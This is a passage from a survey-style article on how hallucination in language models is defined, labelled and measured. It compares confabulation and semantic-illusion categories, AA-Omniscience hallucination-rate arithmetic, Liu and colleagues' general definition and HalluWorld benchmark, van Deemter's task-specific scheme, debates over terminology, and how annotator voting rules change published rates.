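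That kappa measures agreement between a procedure and a longer version of itself, so it doesn't show that two annotators would agree on what counts as a confident error. The ten wordings also came from the same pool of 30, so some agreement is automatic.

Testing more wordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts however many wrong ones follow. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the model can't reach the right answer. Some of the correct answers may also be luck. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the wordings produced a correct answer from one model and 13% from the other. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't give the answer away, but a model choosing at random among a few likely answers would sometimes be right too.

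Labelling the question instead of the response creates a larger problem. If a model says "I don't know" to the original question but gets one paraphrase right, the formal rule classes this as a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, even though the model made no false claim when first asked. Conversely, if a model answers "1980" with complete confidence but says "I don't know" to even one other prompt, and never gets the date right, its answer of "1980" does not count as a hallucination.

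Whether a hallucination must be a confident error affects a large share of the labels. Kim and colleagues labelled the errors once using three instructions that asked the model only for an answer, and again after adding a fourth that invited it to say "I don't know".

| Share of incorrect responses | Answer-only instructions | With an invitation to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
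| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |
| Total counted as hallucinations | 98% | 68% |

The share of errors counted as hallucinations fell by 30 percentage points because the labelling included one more instruction. The model's answers to the original questions need not have changed. The fall still shows that many confident errors come from models that will express doubt if a prompt allows it. This fits the argument that models guess because they are expected to answer.

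### What existing detectors pick up

Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They ran the methods on trivia and other short factual questions, with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods received only the original questions, not the paraphrases or the labels.

Seven of the methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as hedging in the text, disagreement between repeated answers, or patterns in the model's internal activity. The table gives their average scores. A higher score means the method rated the response as more likely to be a hallucination.

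| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, answer-only labels | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Average score, labels with the invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, labels with the invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to the category that Kim and colleagues don't regard as hallucination. They also missed half the confabulations that remained when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". This is as expected for methods that look for hedges in the text, because a confident error contains none. Methods that use the model's internal activity did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions. Methods varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points for the share of errors missed,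 so small gaps in the table mean little.

Correcting the errors was even harder than detecting them. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

If a dataset's creator labels every response that isn't correct as a hallucination, a detector gets credit for flagging "I don't know". On a dataset that uses the narrower definition, the same flag is a false alarm. Two teams could therefore report quite different accuracy for the same detector even if they agree on which responses are correct.

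### When a hedge still misleads

The case for counting hedged errors is that readers may believe them anyway. Someone who asks when the bridge opened and reads "I'm not sure, but maybe 1980" has no other date, and may well repeat this one without the "maybe". The answer could still be a hallucination under Reiter's standard, which counts any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue.

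A rule that excuses every hedged error is also easy to exploit. A developer could make a model add "I may be wrong" to every answer. None of its errors would then count as hallucinations under the narrower definition, even though its answers would contain the same false dates. Readers would soon learn to ignore the warning.

Hedges are useful only if a model hedges more often when it is more likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing something similar by giving a model different confidence thresholds and checking whether its accuracy and error rate change accordingly. A dataset creator could use such evidence to decide whether a model's hedges deserve credit. A labeller who sees only a single answer can judge a hedge only by its wording.

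Confidence is a poor test for hallucination in summaries. The news item about the Forth Bridge states that the bridge *will* close this weekend. A summary that says it *may* close is less confident but also less faithful, because it adds a doubt that isn't in the source, and a labeller who excused hedged claims would accept it.

### What counts as a hedge

Researchers who agree to excuse uncertain answers still have to decide which answers are uncertain. Kim and colleagues' general definition of expressed uncertainty includes low-confidence answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ...". Under their formal definitions, however, a response is uncertain only if the model refuses to answer or reports a confidence of zero. "Maybe 1980", with a stated confidence of 30%, would count as expressed uncertainty under the general definition but could be a hallucination under the formal ones.

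Instructions also affect how much hedging a labeller sees. The paraphrase experiment used answer-only instructions, which left the model little room to add "but I'm not sure", so a confident-looking "1980" may partly reflect the format.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a question-answering benchmark by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, draws the line differently. Its instructions for the LLM judge include a question about who proposed a thought experiment involving fake barns. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. In the sample response, the model says it doesn't know, then suggests that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The judge has to mark this "not attempted". The answer "It was probably Alvin Goldman" also suggests Goldman with some doubt, but under the same instructions it would presumably be incorrect, since the model neither refuses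 nor states that it doesn't know.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, faced the same difficulty with questions about images. They generated 600 pictures with a crucial detail missing, such as a clock without hands, and asked three models about that detail. They first describe any specific answer other than an explicit refusal as a hallucination, since the detail isn't there. But under their instructions, human labellers also accept a response that "expresses appropriate uncertainty". A labeller who read "the clock might show three" would have to decide whether the uncertainty was appropriate.

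They also had an LLM judge rate the severity of each response from 1 to 5, based on how confident and specific its unsupported content was. This scale lets the judge rate "three o'clock" as more severe than "perhaps around three", though labellers could still disagree about the rating.

Other papers include confidence in their definition of hallucination but don't clearly use it when labeling answers. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) introduces hallucination as a model confidently producing incorrect or unsupported output. It labels answers in English and Arabic by using GPT-4o to judge factual correctness. A judge that considers only correctness will give a confident error and a hedged one the same label.

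### What a published hallucination rate counts

The effect of treating abstentions differently is most visible in published rankings. AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models had to answer them without searching the web or reading a source. The prompt instructs the model to give just the answer, but to make clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer."

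An LLM judge then sorts the responses. For a question whose answer is 24.8, it marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct, "28.0" incorrect, and an admission of not knowing as not attempted. If *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the published rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or getting the answer partly right. Some of those wrong answers are hardly inventions. In one of the judge's examples, the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a piece of software, and "1.5" counts as incorrect because it is incomplete.

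The rate is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Consider two models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong | 9 | 15 |
| Abstained | 1 | 35 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 9% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 9% | 23% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 30% |
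| Wrong or abstained, as a share of all questions | 10% | 50% |

AA-Omniscience's formula gives model A a hallucination rate of 90% and model B a rate of 30%, but a user who asked both models every question would get 9 false answers from A and 15 from B. B is much better, though, at abstaining when it can't answer correctly, which matters to someone asking questions that neither model is likely to get right.

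How a judge treats hedged answers can change these figures substantially. If three of A's wrong answers had begun "I don't know, but it could be ..." and the judge had counted them as abstentions, A's rate would have fallen from 90% to 60%, because it is calculated over only ten questions. Its wrong answers as a share of all questions would have fallen from 9% to 6%.

A model's rate can also rise when it learns something. If B learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had abstained on, it would have 70 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 15 abstentions. Its rate would rise from 30% to 50%, even though it would make no new mistakes.

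Real models show reversals like the one between A and B. According to Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Gemini 3 Pro, another 2025 model, had a higher hallucination rate, 88%, but answered 54% correctly. Those figures work out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

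*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, published in a specialist newsletter, wrongly described the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The same passage reported that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, but a model can't get 54% of all questions right and 88% of them wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, explained that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance.

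Jackson and colleagues also publish an index, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. Multiplied by 100, it is 81 for model A and 35 for model B. A wrong answer lowers the index as much as a right one raises it, so answering raises the expected index only if the model is more than 50% sure. The prompt doesn't state that threshold, although Kalai and colleagues recommend stating it. A model that abstained from every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models first tested.

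When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding, an attempt that might fail can be useful. Kalai and colleagues want to penalise wrong answers more widely, including in SWE-bench, a coding test. The difference between facts and code probably depends on how easily someone can check the result. Running a program often exposes a bad attempt, whereas a reader has to look up a date to find out that it is false.

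Hallucination rates varied widely among leading models in fall 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote that the newer model "hallucinates half as much". Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points at the same time, so for any plausible starting accuracy, the number of wrong answers also fell by about half.

An October update, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy. The lowest hallucination rates on it were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its index was 46, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures imply that, per 100 questions, Fable gave about 22 wrong answers, while Carbon gave about 5 wrong answers and 59 correct ones.

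None of these rates can be compared with those on a summarisation leaderboard, such as the one run by the software company Vectara. Vectara gives each model documents to summarise, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain unsupported material. The denominator includes good summaries, as it does in the 13.7% that Niu and colleagues found for GPT-4's responses. Adding easy documents would therefore lower a model's rate, whereas adding questions that it answers correctly would not change its AA-Omniscience rate. Vectara's leaderboard also tests faithfulness to a document, while AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows without one.

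## One general definition, stated assumptions or a different word

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare partly because each test has its own rule for what counts as a hallucination. Some researchers would use one definition general enough for every task. Others would keep a different definition for each task but make each more precise, and some would stop using the word altogether.

### A general definition with parts to fill in

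Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that a user can observe in a model's output. They think earlier definitions share a structure and differ mainly in what they compare the output with. Anyone who uses their definition has to specify five things.

1. The *reference world* is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a news article, a database, a chess position or the real world. Formally, it consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction, and rules about which combinations of these can occur.
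2. The *view function* determines which part of that world the model can see. For a summary, this is usually the whole article. For a question answered from memory, it is nothing.
3. The *conflict policy* determines which source takes priority when sources disagree.
4. *Claim extraction* breaks the output into claims that a labeller can check one at a time.
5. The *truth function* rates each claim true, false or unknown, given the reference world and the conflict policy.

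Let *x* be the input, *y* the output and *C*(*y*) the claims in it. With reference world *W*, conflict policy *P* and truth function *T*, the output hallucinates if and only if

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false} \quad \text{for at least one claim } c \text{ in } C(y)$$

In their opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. One who works on general-knowledge questions might accept it because it is true. Under the general definition, the two researchers are using different conflict policies, meaning different rules for which source to follow when sources disagree.

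| Claim | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Outside knowledge overrides the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | True | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| Label for the answer | Hallucination | No hallucination |

The first claim is true under both policies because the passage doesn't contradict it. The researchers can now see that they disagree about which source has priority, and that neither has misread the answer.

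A conflict policy may still not settle the label. A labeller who gives priority to the passage could read it as a statement about the stories. "No real address" would then be compatible with the passage, so the answer would pass under both policies.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

Another of their examples is an article reporting that TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems. A model's summary gives the correct revenue, but adds that TechCorp beat expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. The article is the reference world, the model can see all of it, and outside knowledge can't override it. Liu and colleagues rate the revenue claim true and the other two false, so the summary contains a hallucination.

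The claim about expectations is plainly false. The claim about praise is harder to rate, because a chief executive can blame suppliers for a shortfall and praise the company in the same speech. The article neither reports praise nor rules it out, so a careful labeller might choose "unknown". Liu and colleagues rate the claim false because it conflicts with Smith's explanation of the shortfall. Their reference world also includes a rule that the article describes events completely. Taken literally, this means that anything the article leaves out did not happen.

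The definition flags only false claims, so what it flags depends heavily on whether the source is complete. The table applies the definition to the World Heritage detail in the Forth Bridge summary.

| Reference world | Rating of the World Heritage detail | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The news item, which may leave things out | Unknown | No hallucination |
| The news item, assumed to be complete | False | Hallucination |
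| The real world | True | No hallucination |

Liu and colleagues aim for their definition to cover earlier ones, but it doesn't automatically cover the strict faithfulness rule, under which any claim the source doesn't support is a hallucination. To apply that rule, a dataset creator would have to declare the source complete, and labellers would then have to rate a true detail "false" if the source left it out.

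Liu and colleagues don't always assume that the source is complete. In a third example, a user asks about the capital of Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. The model names a capital and adds that the country has two million people. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia has no real capital, so the first claim is false. Liu and colleagues rate the population claim "unknown", because no document gives a figure. The answer contains a hallucination because of the capital, but an answer that invented only the population would not count as one. A labeller who checks for faithfulness would flag that second answer, and one who checks for factual correctness might too, since a country that doesn't exist has no inhabitants.

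Some contradictions would also pass, such as the one about the patient's family history in Reiter's medical summary. If neither of the contradictory claims is in the consultation record, a labeller who checks them separately will count each as unknown.

### What the general definition leaves open

Two teams could adopt this definition and still label the Forth Bridge summary differently because they chose different reference worlds, but they would know why they disagreed. Liu and colleagues accept this, and present the definition as a way to describe what researchers already do, not as the only correct meaning of the word. They would like every benchmark to state its reference world, what information the model can access and how it resolves conflicts.

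They also acknowledge that each part involves choices. Dataset creators must decide how to split an output into claims, and their conflict policies may be subjective. Open questions have no complete reference world, so a benchmark needs a limited substitute from a fixed date, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia. The label then records whether an answer is consistent with that copy, which is a more modest aim than judging whether the answer is true.

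Hedged claims need their own rules. Liu and colleagues' framework covers "1980 is 70% likely to be the year", because someone could show it to be wrong, but not "1980 is likely". Labellers who disagree about whether "maybe 1980" is a hallucination couldn't use the framework to settle the question.

Defining hallucination as a fault in the model's internal picture of the world creates a further difficulty. Liu and colleagues' informal account excludes errors by a model that "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound confident. Their formal rule doesn't exclude them, because it depends only on the claims in the output. The rule therefore flags a semantic illusion, an error the model can avoid when the question is reworded, while the informal account might exclude it. A labeller who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model's internal picture is at fault.

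Researchers who see hallucination mainly as overconfidence might think that better-calibrated models would solve the problem. Liu and colleagues answer this objection with the case of an AI agent that doesn't know a web page has a "Submit" button. The agent could avoid a false claim by admitting its uncertainty, but it would still fail its task. This is a good argument for improving what models know. It has less bearing on labels, because an agent that admits its uncertainty hasn't hallucinated under either account.

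Another objection is that summaries, factual questions and agents need different engineering, so a shared definition is of little use. They answer that a shared definition helps explain why a remedy works in one setting and not in another. Retrieving documents gives a model more facts, which helps it answer factual questions but barely helps it track the state of a running program. A model can also become more faithful in its summaries while becoming less accurate about the world, because faithfulness and accuracy are measured against different reference worlds.

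These are good reasons to state assumptions, but they come from argument and worked examples. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether annotators agree more often when a dataset creator specifies all five parts.

### HalluWorld and labels without annotators

Most of the same researchers also used the definition to build a benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026). It tests models in small artificial worlds where a program can work out the right answer, so nobody has to label the outputs. It has about 1,700 questions in three settings.

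- *Gridworlds* are simple maps of rooms containing objects such as keys, doors and coloured balls. The model reads a description of what an agent has seen and answers questions about it. Some rooms have notice boards with false information, and the conflict policy is that the agent's own observations take priority.
- *Chess* questions concern positions taken from real puzzles and then changed by a series of random legal moves, so that the model can't rely on games it has memorised. A chess program computes the answers.
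- *Terminal* questions concern long records of an AI agent working at a Linux command line. The model might have to report which commands changed a folder, for example.

Some questions test whether a model can read what is in front of it, remember earlier observations, predict the effects of actions or recognise when it lacks evidence, and others combine these skills. The table shows the share of answers that counted as hallucinations for three of the models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, leading models of early 2026, reasoned at length before answering, while the older GPT-4o did not.

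| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds, all questions | 5.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% |
| Chess, all questions | 0.3% | 24.7% | 62.9% |
| Terminal, all questions | 5.9% | 15.7% | 38.4% |
| Gridworlds, uncertainty questions | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Terminal, uncertainty questions | 23.1% | 39.4% | 47.1% |

A model's hallucination rate can vary across tasks even when the definition stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was nearly four times as high in chess as in the gridworlds. Uncertainty questions were among the easiest in the gridworlds and the hardest in the terminal records. Within chess, GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.3% with extended reasoning to 48.3% without it.

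The artificial worlds let researchers change one thing at a time. In one gridworld, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning had to predict whether a gate would stay open. It was wrong 28.4% of the time when it had to infer the rules. Adding a notice board that stated the rules correctly raised the error rate to 42.0%. An experiment like this is much harder to run on news summaries, because changing what the model reads usually changes the task too.

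HalluWorld avoids much of the work that makes labelling difficult. Most questions have short answers in a fixed format, so nobody has to divide a paragraph into claims or decide whether a phrase is a fair paraphrase. But it uses the word "hallucination" very broadly. In one gridworld question, a model has to count blue balls. There are 14, GPT-4o answers 15, and the benchmark records a hallucination, though many annotators would call it a miscount.

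The uncertainty questions also depart from the definition. Suppose a model states that a room it has never seen contains a red ball, and the room does contain one. The claim is true in the reference world, so it isn't a hallucination under the general definition, but HalluWorld counts it as one if the right answer was "can't determine". These questions test whether the model had evidence for its claim, which is close to the faithfulness rule that the definition omits.

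The terminal labels depend partly on an LLM's judgment. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from the recorded sessions and rated whether each had a clear answer, and Liu and colleagues kept only those with the top rating. One question is what a program would most likely have done if the agent had edited a line differently. The expected answer is that the program would have succeeded, but the record can't confirm this because the agent never made that edit. The gridworld and chess labels are more reliable because a program applies known rules to a known state.

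### A precise definition for each task

Van Deemter also wants better definitions, but argues that truthfulness can't mean the same thing for every use of a language model. For example, a restaurant description generated from data may have to express everything in that data, while a summary has to leave things out.

Even for the simplest of these tasks, existing definitions group together errors that differ in their effects. Van Deemter compares these definitions using the cheap Italian restaurant example. Under Dušek and Kasner's 2020 definition, a description contains a hallucination if it doesn't follow logically from the data, and an omission if the data don't follow from it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, and doesn't cover omissions.

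Van Deemter combines the two approaches by asking whether the description follows from the data and whether the data follow from the description. If both are true, the description matches the data. If only the first is true, the description is too weak, and if only the second is true, it is too strong. If neither is true, the description either contradicts the data or is logically independent of them. The last column of the table applies the general definition, treating the data as a reference world that may be incomplete.

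| Description | Dušek and Kasner | The survey | van Deemter | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Italian restaurant" | Omission | Not covered | Too weak | No hallucination |
| "Affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Too strong | No hallucination |
| "Veggie restaurant" | Both | Extrinsic | Independent | No hallucination |
| "Affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Both | Intrinsic | Contradictory | Hallucination |

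Only van Deemter's scheme puts all four descriptions in different categories. It also has a category for texts that contradict themselves, such as "a veggie steak restaurant", so it would catch the medical summary that the general definition could miss.

Even with a logically precise definition, labellers have decisions to make. "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if a restaurant can't serve both cuisines, and "steak" doesn't always mean meat, since a steak can be made of cauliflower. Van Deemter gives further examples from weather reports. If the data put the temperature above 22°C, a labeller has to decide whether "it's a warm day" follows. Only a very literal reader would object that a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" mentions walls that aren't in the data.

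Some disagreements are about a single word. Reiter reports that readers disagreed about whether "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage", from an account of a basketball game, was a hallucination, because some took "frontcourt" to mean two players and others three. An advantage of task-specific rules is that a basketball dataset could define the term in advance, but nobody can anticipate every such word.

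Van Deemter's own study shows how a precise definition can change in use. In a pilot, experts applied the scheme to computer-written advertisements, some of which included claims that didn't follow from the data, such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". Van Deemter encouraged the experts to ignore these claims because a dissatisfied customer would struggle to prove them false in court. As van Deemter acknowledges, this advice replaces the question of whether a claim follows from the data with the question of whether it is likely to be true. Two annotators with the same written scheme could disagree because only one of them had received this advice.

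Task-specific definitions handle omissions better. If a forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, people will assume that none is coming, and the forecast will have misled them if one arrives. The general definition can't flag the forecast, because it covers only claims that the text makes. A summary that gave TechCorp's revenue but left out the missed expectations would also pass. How serious that omission is depends on the summary's purpose, so a definition written for financial news could include a rule about it.

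The two approaches are more similar in practice than they seem. Once a team has chosen a reference world, a conflict policy and a way to extract claims for news summaries, it has a definition of hallucination for news summaries. The general definition is a useful checklist for writing such a definition. The main risk is that a team adopts the general definition's rule of flagging only false claims without noticing that this excludes unsupported ones.

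### Replacing the word

Other researchers object to the word "hallucination" itself. Maleki and colleagues cite two arguments from a psychiatry journal: an AI system has no senses, so it can't perceive something that isn't there, and using the word for a software fault may add to the stigma of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia. These could be sufficient reasons to change the word even if doing so didn't change how anyone labels outputs.

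*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises an argument by Hicks and colleagues (2024) that a language model is indifferent to truth and doesn't misperceive anything. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* adds that treating chatbots as if they were agents may shift blame away from the people who make and use them.

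"Bullshit" may be a fair description of how models produce text, but it would be a poor label for individual answers. It refers to text produced without regard for truth, so it covers correct answers as well as wrong ones. If such a model correctly gives the Forth Bridge's opening year as 1890 in one answer and wrongly gives it as 1980 in another, both answers are bullshit in this sense, and a labeller would still need another word for the wrong one.

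Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" as terms for chatbot errors. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the two things it compares are too different, because nobody can show how their parts correspond, or because the thing it draws on is unclear. They ask what researchers would lose by giving up mental metaphors for these errors, which they call "factual mistakes".

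The plainer term "factual mistake" removes the comparison with the human mind, but it also excludes true statements such as the World Heritage detail, because a factual mistake has to be false. Pantsar and Fabry list Maynez and colleagues, who also used "hallucination" for true additions to summaries, among those who describe chatbot mistakes as hallucinations. Replacing "hallucination" with "factual mistake" throughout the work of Maynez and colleagues would change its results.

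The other proposed replacements for "hallucination" are also defined inconsistently, as Maleki and colleagues found when they collected definitions. One paper defined "fabrication" as text that is "cogent but not necessarily true", which could include the World Heritage detail. Another defined "fact fabrication" as invented, inaccurate information that isn't in the training data, which excludes it. Other papers used "fabrication" or "confabulation" without defining them. "Confabulation" can mean any plausible but incorrect response, but Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident errors that persist through every rewording of a question.

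Maleki and colleagues favour "fact fabrication" for many cases, partly because "confabulation" and "delusion" are also linked to mental illness. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid stigma. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ban or replace a term as well established as "hallucination".

If annotators have a written rule, changing the name of the label shouldn't change their decisions. An annotator who must flag every unsupported claim will flag the World Heritage detail whether the label is "hallucination" or "fabrication". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* similarly argues that criticizing the word doesn't remove the problem of measurement.

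The word could matter more when the instructions don't define it, as in five of the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues studied. Annotators would then have to rely on its everyday meaning. "Fabrication" suggests that the model made something up, so annotators might flag an invented quotation but overlook a distorted figure. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same outputs and instructions that differ only in that word.

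New terms would remove a conflict only if they separated the things people disagree about. If annotators recorded "unsupported by the source" and "false about the world" separately, they could agree that the World Heritage detail is unsupported but true. Anyone who published a single hallucination rate from those labels would still have to decide whether to count that detail as a hallucination.

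## How dataset creators turn the same judgements into different labels

Dataset creators make choices that affect the labels even if their paper never defines hallucination. They choose how much text annotators judge at a time (a phrase, a sentence or a whole text), what scale annotators use, and how to combine several people's answers into one label. Two teams can therefore publish different labels from identical judgements.

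### Scores and votes

*TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) converted 11 existing datasets to a single yes-or-no label for whether a text is consistent with its source, in order to compare automatic checkers across datasets whose annotators had answered quite different questions. Its written definition is strict faithfulness, but the annotations were already finished, so the researchers could only decide how to convert them.

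Two of the datasets contain model-written summaries of news articles. In SummEval, three experts and five crowd workers scored each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article. Honovich and colleagues set the crowd workers' scores aside and count a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. In QAGS-C, which has 235 summaries, three annotators saw one sentence at a time and answered yes or no to whether it was consistent with the article. A summary counts as consistent only if every sentence got a yes from at least two of the three.

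Suppose three experts give a summary 5, 5 and 4. The SummEval rule labels it inconsistent, the same label it gives a summary with scores of 1, 1 and 1. If the majority decides and the 4 counts as a vote against, the summary is consistent by two votes to one. Dataset creators also have to choose whether a 4 should count as a vote against, since the expert may have seen a small but definite error or just a debatable paraphrase.

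Atasoy and colleagues, who later had people review disputed labels from both datasets, give hallucination rates of 18.4% for SummEval and 51.9% for QAGS-C. SummEval has the stricter vote but the lower rate, so the summaries in the two datasets must differ a great deal. Some of SummEval's come from extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article and so have little opportunity to add anything that isn't in it.

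The BBC summaries collected by Maynez and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because two teams converted the same annotations into labels. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word, which gave hallucination rates between 73% and 79%. Honovich and colleagues took a majority vote on whether each summary contained any hallucination, and labelled 89.8% of the same 2,500 summaries inconsistent.

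Dataset creators can apply the same rule and still get different labels. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) also required three scores of 5 for SummEval, but it reports that 90.6% of the summaries are consistent, while Honovich and colleagues report 81.6%. *SummaC* used 1,700 summaries instead of 1,600, but even if all 100 extra summaries were consistent, the share would rise only to about 83%. The two teams must also have prepared the data differently in some other way.

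### How much the voting rule matters

Suppose each of three annotators has a 10% chance of flagging a text as a hallucination, independently of the others.

| Flags needed | Calculation | Texts labelled as hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |
| At least two | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1³ | 0.1% |

The first row uses the SummEval rule, under which one expert's doubt is enough for a hallucination label, and the second uses a majority vote. The annotators are equally strict in every row, but the first rule produces nearly ten times as many hallucination labels as the second.

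Real annotators aren't independent, because they will all flag an obvious error. If the three always flagged the same 10% of texts, every rule would give a rate of 10%. The voting rule matters only when annotators disagree, and the best rule depends on why they disagree. If annotators often miss errors, a single flag is probably right, and a majority vote discards it. If single flags mostly come from one annotator with an unusually strict definition, a majority vote gives a label closer to what most readers would say.

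### Phrases, sentences and whole texts

A majority vote on each sentence can still produce a strict rule for the whole text. With the annotators above, each sentence has about a 3% chance of being flagged. If a text has ten such sentences and all of them must pass, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

so 26% of texts count as hallucinations, almost as many as when a single flag condemned a whole text. Longer texts fare worse under this rule even if each sentence is just as good. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues found that longer responses generally contained more hallucinated passages.

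In TRIVIA+, their dataset of answers based on supplied passages, Chen and colleagues give each answer the label of its least faithful sentence. One answer, about the Battle of Gettysburg, has three sentences. The passage supports the first and third, but the second includes a figure of over 50,000 casualties that the passage doesn't give. Chen and colleagues therefore count the whole answer as unfaithful, though it would count as faithful if the majority of sentences decided the label. They are also releasing the sentence labels, which lets other researchers try a different rule.

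Judging sentences separately can even reverse a unanimous verdict. In this invented case, each annotator objects to a different sentence.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sentence 2 | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Sentence 3 | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Whole summary | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Under the QAGS-C rule, the summary is consistent because no two annotators flagged the same sentence. If the dataset's creators had asked about the whole summary rather than each sentence, all three annotators would have said it contained a hallucination.

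Annotators agree less often when they judge smaller units of text. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of marked passages. Two people can agree that a response is faulty but object to different words in it.

Researchers who need one label per response then discard much of this detail. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, counts a RAGTruth answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked passage of any type. A long answer with one inferred detail gets the same label as an entirely invented answer.

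Creators also decide which faults to count. One dataset that Laban and colleagues converted had eight types of error. They counted the five concerning accuracy and ignored the three concerning fluency. A dialogue dataset in TRUE had separate categories for hallucinated, off-topic and generic replies, and Honovich and colleagues labelled all three "inconsistent". Niu and colleagues used restaurant data in which some fields were empty. If the field for outdoor seating is empty and the model writes that there is none, they count a hallucination, because an empty field doesn't mean "no". They tag these cases so that others can leave them out.

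### Labels from word overlap

Many studies of question answering use no annotators at all, and label each answer by its ROUGE-L score against a short reference answer. In the usual version, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{a + r}$$

where *a* and *r* are the numbers of words in the answer and the reference, and *L* is the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. The words don't have to be next to each other. The table applies two of the cut-offs that Valjakka and colleagues list, 0.3 and 0.5, to the question of when the Forth Bridge opened.

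| Reference | Answer | Score | Cut-off of 0.3 | Cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1890" | "1890" | 1.00 | Correct | Correct |
| "1890" | "It opened in 1890" | 0.40 | Correct | Hallucination |
| "1890" | "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" | 0.29 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "1890" | "1980" | 0.00 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "4 March 1890" | "4 March 1980" | 0.67 | Correct | Correct |

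When the reference is one word, the cut-off limits how long a correct answer can be. The answer can have up to five words if it must score above 0.3, but only two if it must score above 0.5. "Opened in 1890" scores exactly 0.5, so it passes in a paper that requires at least 0.5 and fails in one that requires more.

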